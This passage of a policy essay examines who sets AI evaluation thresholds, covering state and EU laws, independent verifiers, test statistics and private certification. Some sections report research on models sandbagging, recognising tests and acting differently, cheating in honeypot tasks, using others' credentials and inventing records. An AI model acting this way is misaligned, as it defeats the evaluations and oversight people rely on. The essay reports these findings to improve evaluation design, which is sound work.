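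Illinois's SB 315 also sets a compute threshold in law and leaves capability or risk thresholds to developers, but it requires an independent audit from 2028. Because the state sets no capability threshold, an auditor mainly has to check whether the developer is following its published framework. The audit could expose a developer that ignored its own rules, but it would be less useful against one that followed lenient rules.

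| Law | Public compute threshold | Who sets the capability or risk thresholds | Compulsory outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The developer | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | The developer | Audit from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | 10^25 operations | The provider, subject to the regulator's review | Outside evaluation for those that sign the code, with exceptions |

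### The European code of practice

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one the American states use, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is covered in the EU but not in California. The European Commission can change the figure without a new Act. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk.

For capability thresholds, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign its safety chapter agree to define tiers of risk for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above anything the provider's model has reached. The provider must also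 explain how it decides that a risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin, and it must not go ahead with the model if the risk is unacceptable.

The provider therefore still chooses the cut-off. But it has to send its framework to the EU's AI Office, which can question the choice, and the Commission can demand further safeguards under the Act. Providers that can't predict what the regulator will accept may come to want an official number, as Victorian shipowners did.

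Signing the code makes it easier to show compliance with the AI Act, but the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Official European standards would have a stronger effect, because once the EU adopts one, a provider that meets it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Private standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, so they will be setting thresholds for the government rather than ahead of it.

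### California's independent verifiers

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 creates a process for designating IVOs, the private assessors that CSIS wants governments to license. AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more broadly.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency decides which auditors qualify as IVOs. An applicant must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify the measures and methods behind its assessment. The agency must also consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. It can suspend or remove an IVO for reasons including misrepresentation, poor record-keeping and lapses in cybersecurity.

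The state sets criteria for choosing assessors but not for passing an AI system. Each applicant proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies", according to the bill's text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Two IVOs could therefore lawfully test the same model against different cut-offs. The agency must review its own criteria regularly and take existing standards into account. Its advisory working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts.

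An IVO can take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result. A developer can still choose a lenient IVO, which was part of the problem in Gujarat.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require auditors to register before they offer or sell any audit needed for compliance with California law, according to a law-firm summary on Mondaq. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and for 12 months they may not assign a person to audit something that person was responsible for at the client. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit and how the client should fix any problems. Auditors must keep the records for at least ten years.

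Newsom brought some of the deadlines forward nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets 1 May 2027 for publishing the IVO criteria, which SB 813 had required by the start of 2028, and 1 December 2027 for the part of the law that covers the auditor registry. Mondaq's summary gives both dates for the registry's opening, but the order supports the later one.

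### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 makes an audit performed under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Suppose a developer gets its AI agent certified through such an audit in March, and in June the agent damages equipment at a hospital, which sues. The court could consider the audit, but the audit alone would not decide the case. Earlier versions of the bill would have given developers much more protection.

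- In the first AI version of the bill, the certificate would have been a defence to liability. The hospital would probably have lost even if the developer had been careless.
- In a later version, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, but the hospital could have rebutted this with evidence.
- Under the final law, the court weighs the audit together with the other evidence.

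The final rule is close to *The T.J. Hooper*, and it does not let a private assessor decide a lawsuit in advance. It could also help the hospital: if the auditor had warned about the fault in March and the developer had ignored the warning, the report would be strong evidence of carelessness. Mondaq's summary suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though it notes that the exact meaning is unclear.

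The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed the bill two weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that California was creating official assessors before deciding which uses of AI needed an outside audit or what the audit should examine. It also objected that the bill didn't require applicants to have minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independent validation of their methods. A weak assessor could therefore gain credibility from the state's approval. The group preferred international standards, and risk management programmes and impact assessments that companies run themselves.

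The group's most specific complaint was about liability. The bill referred to audits under an "identified" standard but didn't explain who identifies the standard or how. If courts can consider an audit, companies may feel they have to buy one, so a voluntary audit could become what the group called "a de facto expectation". The group asked legislators to state that not having an audit can't by itself prove negligence. The final law protects a company from liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but doesn't mention companies that never had an audit.

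Earlier in the summer, Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, had argued that independent experts could write strong standards and adapt them quickly as the technology changed. The assembly committee's analysis noted that California had no audit requirement yet, and that this gap mattered more as support for outside evaluation grew. It quoted Anthropic's 2024 argument that nobody yet knew the right standards for testing AI, and that the way to learn was to build a trial system. By June 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold, with the power to block unsafe releases.

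Anthropic's argument reasonably answers the charge that the law is premature, since Illinois will need competent auditors by 2028 and California's process could help identify some. Virginia has more cautiously chosen to study IVOs. The objection about qualifications is harder to answer. Legislators originally planned for a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but they removed it on 24 August, which the software industry welcomed. IVOs now mostly choose their own methods, so the quality of the system depends on how strictly the agency selects applicants.

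### California considers setting the standards itself

Newsom's executive order also asked for advice on stronger laws by 16 November 2026. The agency published its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that day. The report recommends that "the state, not companies themselves" set baseline standards for AI developers, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

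California has proposed compulsory independent testing of AI models during training, development and release, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The proposal would also let the state order the shutdown of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat and limit the use of AI to design more AI.

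These changes would reduce developers' control over thresholds but leave assessors with some. If the state required a model to resist misuse reliably, an IVO would still have to decide how many attacks to try and how many could succeed before the model failed the test. These decisions would be much like the auditor's earlier choice about which attempted refunds count as failures.

The report therefore asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The Gujarat trial likewise stopped plants from choosing their own auditors.

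None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on the recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### A classified federal threshold

The federal government has set a threshold for AI's cyber capabilities that the public can't see. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release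 it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Officials finalised the details of this voluntary scheme in August but hadn't published them by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Conner, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), called it a de facto licensing system and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

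The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that research centres the government already funds serve as independent assessors. Government control of a threshold also doesn't guarantee independence from politics. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre had received requests to report informally to the White House.

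A public authority has now set a threshold for cyber risk, so the interim period may be over for that risk. But the federal threshold determines only which models the government gets to see early, and developers still decide under their own frameworks what safeguards they must have before release. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires adequate safeguards before release once a model reaches the High level, and also during development once it reaches Critical.

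Federal policy relies on AI companies' promises for most safeguards. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The accord doesn't name a government auditor or a common test method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

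CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. OpenAI had already signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access will include unreleased models, training data and source code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is much more access than most outside testers have had, but OpenAI chose the evaluators itself.

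Congress may replace some of these promises with law. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it addresses risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The original version would have barred states from adding their own duties in those areas. In November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Deciding whether Illinois's audit duty, for example, is more protective than the federal one could be difficult if the two laws require auditors to check different things.

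## What an AI evaluation threshold must specify, and what a test can show

An evaluation threshold is the evaluation result at which a developer, buyer, insurer or regulator must act. Whoever writes one must specify eight things before anyone can compare a result with it. The table gives an example for a bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts.

| Item | The bank's choice |
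|---|---|
| System and version | One named version of the model, with fixed standing instructions |
| Tools and safeguards | The chatbot can look up accounts but can't move money, and its output filter is on |
| Task set | Questions picked at random from last month's customer messages |
| Effort | Testers ask each question once and don't try to trick the chatbot |
| Scoring | An employee checks each answer, and any wrong figure counts as a failure |
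| Cut-off | A failure rate below 0.1% |
| Allowance for error | The bank must be 95% confident that the true rate is below the cut-off |
| Consequence | The bank doesn't launch the chatbot until it passes |

Published results often omit some of these, and Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true, because a change to an AI system can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. The bank would therefore have to test again if it switched to a newer model.

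Changing one item in a threshold's specification can reverse the verdict. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with an extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. If the cut-off were 10%, Fable 5.2 would fail without the line and pass with it. The older Fable 5.1 would fail either way, at 57% and 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

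### How many clean tests are enough

The bank needs an allowance for error because a chatbot can pass by luck. If it fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, its chance of getting through n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n when that rate is small. After 1,000 clean tests, the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.3%. It needs about 3,000 clean tests to show a rate below 0.1%. A chatbot that failed 0.1% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row, but only a 5% chance of passing 3,000.

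Each failure raises the number of tests the bank needs.

| Failures | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 5 | About 10,500 |

Suppose the chatbot fails 5 of 5,000 tests. It is a long way from passing, even though the observed failure rate of 0.1% looks borderline, because the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 0.21%. If the true rate were 0.21%, 5,000 tests would produce between 10 and 11 failures on average, and five or fewer about one time in 20.

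The bank also has to decide the number of tests in advance. Otherwise, a developer could keep running batches of 3,000 until one had no failures. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one such batch in ten.

At one million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. To show that the chatbot would fail less than once a day on average, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure. Confirming aviation's one-in-a-billion limit this way would take three billion flight hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of an aircraft's parts. A language model has no comparable parts whose failure rates engineers could combine.

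### Tests that are related or untypical

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. A benchmark of questions that people find easy shows how both assumptions can fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions of a task, such as counting objects in a picture.

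If a model solved all 544 problems in the benchmark, and the problems were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 3/544, or about 0.6%. But the benchmark consists of 136 problems in four versions each. If a model that can solve one version can always solve the other three, there are only 136 independent tests, and the bound rises to 3/136, or about 2.2%. AIUC-1's test totals have the same problem because they count variations on one attack separately.

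Kelly and colleagues also deliberately chose untypical questions, starting each family from one that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries. A model will therefore probably fail more often on this benchmark than on everyday questions. The bank's sample of real messages is more typical, but customers may ask different things once they know they are talking to a chatbot.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five would pass a 95% cut-off on single tries, but none would pass it on consistency. Some of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time. Still, a company that wants to automate a task with many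 steps needs to know the lower figure.

### When a low score means little

The bank wants to see few failures, and every clean test gives it a little more confidence. A model, by contrast, crosses a capability threshold by succeeding at something dangerous. One success can prove that the model has the ability, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts may mean only that the testers used the wrong instructions, gave the model too few tools or stopped too early. The 3/n rule doesn't help, because it covers only the methods the testers tried.

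A test's time limit can change its result. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, the simulated company network, in all 12 attempts. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes, unless the model had worked faster under a deadline. A tester with a smaller budget could have concluded that the model lacked the ability. AISI treats its results as a minimum and expects the model's real capabilities to be greater.

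The starting conditions matter just as much. After the setup error that let the models start inside Zero Energy, AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the network, Mathur reports. A threshold that only required a model to "compromise a hardened network" would let testers choose either starting position.

More thorough testing may not reveal what a model can do if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer has an interest in a low score on a dangerous capability, and a model might learn to produce one. A capability threshold therefore needs to specify a minimum testing effort, such as the number of attempts, the computing budget and the testers' skill, and require some check for sandbagging.

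### Models that recognise tests

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify the tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

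The researchers also found that scores depend on the effort put into choosing the questions. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen because they worked well on one of the models. Choosing the best questions for each model raised some scores by as much as 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

These scores show what a model can do when asked directly, but not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent test prompts and real ones differently internally, even before anyone asks. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

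In an OpenAI study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real coding sessions (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave well in a test and badly afterwards, as when some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the test struck.

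The models mentioned that they might be in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 24% of real sessions. The purpose they attributed to the test seems to have mattered most. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because they treated the warning as a trick. The study matched tests to real sessions only roughly, and it covered only six models.

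Fable 5.2 cheated on about 10% of runs across peralice's whole honeypot benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. This suggests that it had become better at spotting traps, not more honest. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

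Anthropic looks inside its models, as well as at what they write, for signs that they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such recognition had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the influence made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the model's score before comparing it with a threshold.

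OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that misbehaviour can look more or less common than it is when models recognise that they are being tested, and that newer models may recognise a test that earlier ones did not. Models can recognise even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. The company therefore also monitors models in training and real use, and devotes a lot of computing power to automated auditors, which have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records. An insurer or outside auditor can check a test against real use in this way only if the developer shares its logs.

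### Benchmarks that models overtake

A threshold also goes out of date as models improve. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, rose from 8.3% at its release in January 2025 to 48.4% by February 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. If an insurer had set a 40% cut-off in early 2025 to identify exceptionally capable models, a model would have passed it within about a year.

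Tests designed to last have fared no better. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A model had first completed an easier AISI simulation, of a small, weakly defended network, only in April. Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions for Humanity's First Exam in May and June 2026, choosing ones that leading models got wrong. By November, the best models answered nearly all of them on a single try. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit new questions that models still fail.

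Scores on a new version of a test can't be compared directly with earlier results, because 60% on the new version may be harder or easier to reach than 60% on the old one. Testers can run both versions on the same models for a while and compare the scores. This works only if some models still score in the middle range on both, since a model that gets everything right on the old test can't be used to compare their difficulty.

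### From a score to harm

A precise score still doesn't show how much harm a model will cause. Koessler and colleagues suggest filling this gap with risk models, which map the steps between a capability and the harm it could lead to. The following numbers are invented, but they show how one works. Suppose 200 criminal groups a year want to use a model for a certain kind of cyberattack, and 10% of them get past its safeguards. The model raises a group's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and a successful attack costs $50 million. The expected extra damage is:

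200 × 10% × 2% × $50 million = $20 million a year.

A developer that would accept no more than $10 million a year could work backwards and set its capability threshold at 1 percentage point of extra success. But that threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If only 1% of groups got past the safeguards, the same $10 million limit would allow the model to add 10 percentage points.

An evaluation can inform only part of this calculation. It might show that a model can take over a simulated network, but analysts must still estimate how much this raises a criminal group's chance of success, allowing for obstacles that Zero Energy left out, such as a security team. Because there have been so few AI incidents, they have to rely heavily on expert judgement.

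The UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a judgement of this kind after the Zero Energy result. According to Engadget, it warned that attackers with such a model could compromise some British businesses' networks, and advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This advice is useful to a company deciding whether to replace old systems, but it includes no probability or cost that a developer could compare with a risk threshold.

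Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to real harm by watching experts work with its models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

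Time saved is a better guide to misuse than a quiz score because it shows what skilled people can do with the model. But it is still a proxy, and participants may overestimate how much time they saved. People may also work faster without producing good work. No report in the exercise has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but objected that the company had not made clear what higher number would have changed its conclusion. The exercise had a system, a task, a time limit and expert graders, but no published cut-off.

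## Should private bodies set AI evaluation thresholds?

The argument that they should has four premises:

1. Governments will not set adequate thresholds in time.
2. Private bodies have the knowledge and the motive to set useful ones.
3. An imperfect threshold is better than none.
4. Someone can replace it with a better one later.

How well the premises hold depends on the risk and on what the threshold is for. A badly chosen threshold for when a developer must add safeguards does limited damage, because the developer can always add them sooner. A badly chosen pass mark used to assure buyers that a model is safe can do more damage, because buyers may stop checking for themselves.

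### Are governments too slow?

Technology often changes faster than lawmakers can write rules for it. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes how European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act, assuming that each AI system had a particular use. ChatGPT then reached 100 million users in two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. In 2024, California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill with a compute threshold. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less training compute, so the bill might have missed models like it.

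Mueller and Yoo expect regulators to keep lagging behind AI development. Regulators usually have to take public comments and assess the impact before changing a rule, and they learn about new techniques later than the people who invent them. They also struggle to hire those people, since salaries for new AI PhDs can reach $800,000.

But governments can set thresholds quickly when they want to. Hadfield and Clark (2026) recount in *Regulatory Markets* that China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and that by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into tests with pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. These thresholds are public but crude. A model could answer 25 questions in a test of 500 forbidden ones and still pass, and the percentage counts a mildly offensive answer the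 same as a dangerous one.

Western governments have also started building tests. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for private verification, argued in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the US government should license private testers because "the tests don't exist yet". Britain's AISI has since shown that a public body can build a demanding test in five months, at least for cyberattacks.

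Legislators are acting too. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that a draft federal bill on frontier AI appeared in the same week of June 2026 as the president's executive order, soon after Illinois legislators passed their audit law. The draft became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would give officials 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks. But developers would still identify their own risk thresholds. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

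American and European governments have been too slow to publish capability thresholds for models already on sale. That is a good reason for a private body to set thresholds now, but it is not a good reason to assume that governments will stay slow.

### Knowledge and motive are in different places

Developers learn what a new model can do before anyone else, and insurers want fewer accidents because they pay for them, but these are different companies. Developers earn money by releasing their models. CSIS points out that insurers can't see whether the safeguards a customer claims to have actually exist. Certifiers see the test results, but they are paid by the companies they test, as the auditors in Gujarat were.

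Insurers and independent verifiers might make up for each other's weaknesses, but people disagree about which to establish first. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers have no trusted outside assessment of catastrophic AI risks, and that independent verification would allow an insurance market to develop. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which rewards leniency, so the law should instead require insurance and let insurers back the assessments with their own money.

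Both objections are sound. Insurers can't price risks they have no way to test, and testers have little reason to be strict when the developer can replace them. Having insurers choose and pay the testers would address both problems better than insurance or verification alone.

Private bodies also lack some of the information needed to set thresholds. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. Estimating harm requires both kinds of information, so a company that sets a threshold alone has to guess how many capable criminals or terrorists would use its model.

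Mueller and Yoo would rely on open standards bodies, in which companies negotiate with academics, engineers and civil society groups, more than on any single firm. They accept that large companies can dominate these bodies by employing full-time standards staff. But they argue that chipmakers, cloud providers, model developers and app makers have competing interests, which stops any one group from controlling the result. This may protect small companies from large ones, but it does less for people outside the industry, because all of these businesses gain when customers adopt AI sooner.

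A voting rule would probably help outsiders more. If civil society groups made up 15% of a standards body, the other 85% could in theory declare a consensus over their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring a consensus within each group instead.

### When a weak threshold is worse than none

Mueller and Yoo think the fair comparison for a private threshold is whatever would exist without it. For many AI evaluations, that is a decision inside a company with no stated limit. They use the economist Harold Demsetz's term "nirvana fallacy" for rejecting a private threshold by comparing it with an ideal regulator.

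Koessler and colleagues likewise urge companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. Every release already involves somebody accepting some level of risk, whether or not the company has written down a limit.

Still, a weak threshold can do more harm than no threshold if people trust it too much. Suppose 100 hospitals could buy the same AI agent. Without a certificate, 20 of them buy it, and each has a 2% chance of a serious data leak in a year, for an average of 0.4 leaks a year. A certifier then sets a pass mark, and the developer improves the agent to meet it, cutting each hospital's chance of a leak to 1%. But because hospitals trust the certificate, 80 buy the agent instead of 20, and the average rises to 0.8 leaks a year.

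The threshold made the agent safer but doubled the number of leaks. It may still have been worthwhile, because 60 more hospitals now have a useful tool. But the hospitals can only judge whether it was worthwhile if they know the certificate means a 1% risk rather than a negligible one. Mueller and Yoo themselves warn that a standard written before anyone knows what works may give "only the illusion of safety".

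A private threshold can also delay a public one. Mueller and Yoo list the wish to "forestall heavier-handed government oversight" among companies' reasons for joining open standards bodies, so some participants may count delay as a benefit. The historical record is mixed. Lloyd's Register gave Parliament freeboard tables that were nearly ready to become law, but OSHA could not replace the exposure limits it took from the hygienists. One difference is that the Board of Trade had experts examine and amend the tables first, while OSHA adopted the limits almost unexamined.

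False assurance is less of a danger when crossing a threshold only adds precautions. Koessler and colleagues suggest, for example, that crossing one could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests with outsiders. If the threshold is too high, the company loses an early warning, but no buyer receives a certificate.

### Will anyone replace it?

Supporters of private testing argue that tests are easier to replace if the law doesn't specify them. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving test methods to competing organisations, whose licences the government could revoke if, for example, new technology made their methods obsolete.

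Better standards do sometimes win. In the 1980s many governments backed computer networking standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had planned in advance. The protocols that prevailed came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers judged proposals by whether they worked in practice. Mueller and Yoo conclude that standards bodies should test before they standardise. The case doesn't show that private bodies do better than public ones, because ISO is also private. Users could also see which network worked, but AI users can't compare two thresholds for biological weapons that way.

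OSHA's 1971 limits show that interim thresholds can go unreplaced for half a century, and this is more likely when regulators copy one another. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seemed to have reviewed and copied the risk thresholds of other industries or countries. The first published threshold for an AI risk could therefore spread simply because it was first.

Some revision rules also work in only one direction. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a developer could match a 10^26 model with:

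10^26 ÷ 3³ = about 3.7 × 10^24 operations.

The new model would be as dangerous as the old one, but officials could not bring it under the law without going back to Congress.

### Who is entitled to choose the cut-off?

A threshold based on good evidence can still lack legitimacy, meaning that the people exposed to the risk have no good reason to accept the decision of whoever set it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this AI's "democratic deficit".

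Hadfield and Clark give steam boiler standards as an example of unobjectionable private standards. Boilers on American riverboats sometimes exploded, and in 1836 the private Franklin Institute produced standards for building and maintaining them. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so Hadfield and Clark see little need for democratic oversight in that case. They contrast this with a 2021 ISO report that offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems. People disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair, and outside AI, judges, juries and regulators settle such disputes. ISO's work is also hard for the public to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 of its AI standards, under a licence that forbids sharing them.

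The contrast is a little too neat, because a stronger boiler costs more and someone had to decide how much strength was worth paying for. AI evaluation thresholds also mix the two kinds of question. How to test whether a model can break into a network is mostly a technical matter, but engineers have no special authority to decide how much extra risk of a break-in people should accept in return for better software.

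Mueller and Yoo reply that a private body can earn legitimacy by working openly and letting a wide range of people take part. They add that companies lobby governments too, which is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a public body always represents the public. But voters can remove a government, while people harmed by a standards committee's decisions usually have no vote on who sits on it.

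Koessler and colleagues take account of both concerns. They want companies to experiment now, but regard regulators as the most legitimate people to eventually decide how much risk is acceptable. On this view, a company may set a threshold because nobody else has, but loses that justification once a competent public authority is ready to set one.

### Licensed regulators, opt-in certification and compulsory insurance

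Three proposals are meant to combine private expertise with public authority. Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes voluntary certification in return for legal protection, and AI Frontiers proposes compulsory insurance.

| Proposal | Who chooses the cut-off | Why developers take part | What discourages leniency |
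|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government sets the outcome, and private regulators turn it into tests | The law requires it | A lenient regulator can lose its licence |
| Opt-in certification | Licensed private bodies | They gain protection from some lawsuits | When a body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection |
| Compulsory insurance | Mostly insurers | The law requires it | Insurers pay when they are wrong |

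In a regulatory market, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because all of them would have to achieve the outcome the government set. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate, and a private regulator might analyse data from the cars to find dangerous behaviour early. Officials would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

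Hadfield and Clark warn that competition needs several regulators with several customers each, which is unlikely if only two or three companies build a type of AI. Governments may also fail to supervise the private regulators properly. Nobody formally oversaw the credit rating agencies before 2008, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. A regulatory market also depends on government action, because officials still have to set the outcome and check that regulators achieve it.

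Ball, a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, would protect certified developers from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing a model. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators aren't liable for frauds that callers commit. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of its models. Under this proposal, Hugging Face could probably still have sued OpenAI over the July 2026 break-in, but a company attacked by a criminal using a certified model usually could not have sued the developer.

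His safeguard against lenient certifiers is that when a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $5 million a year, and losing the legal protection would cost the developer $100 million. The threat works only if the developer thinks the government is more than 5% likely to revoke the licence in a given year. Developers may not believe the risk is that high for a certifier that covers most of the industry, because revoking its licence would punish careful developers along with careless ones.

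Ball accepts that legislators could offer less protection, such as full protection only for incidents below $500 million. Connecticut's law does offer less, according to AI Frontiers. Its pilot scheme lets the state approve up to five independent verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it.

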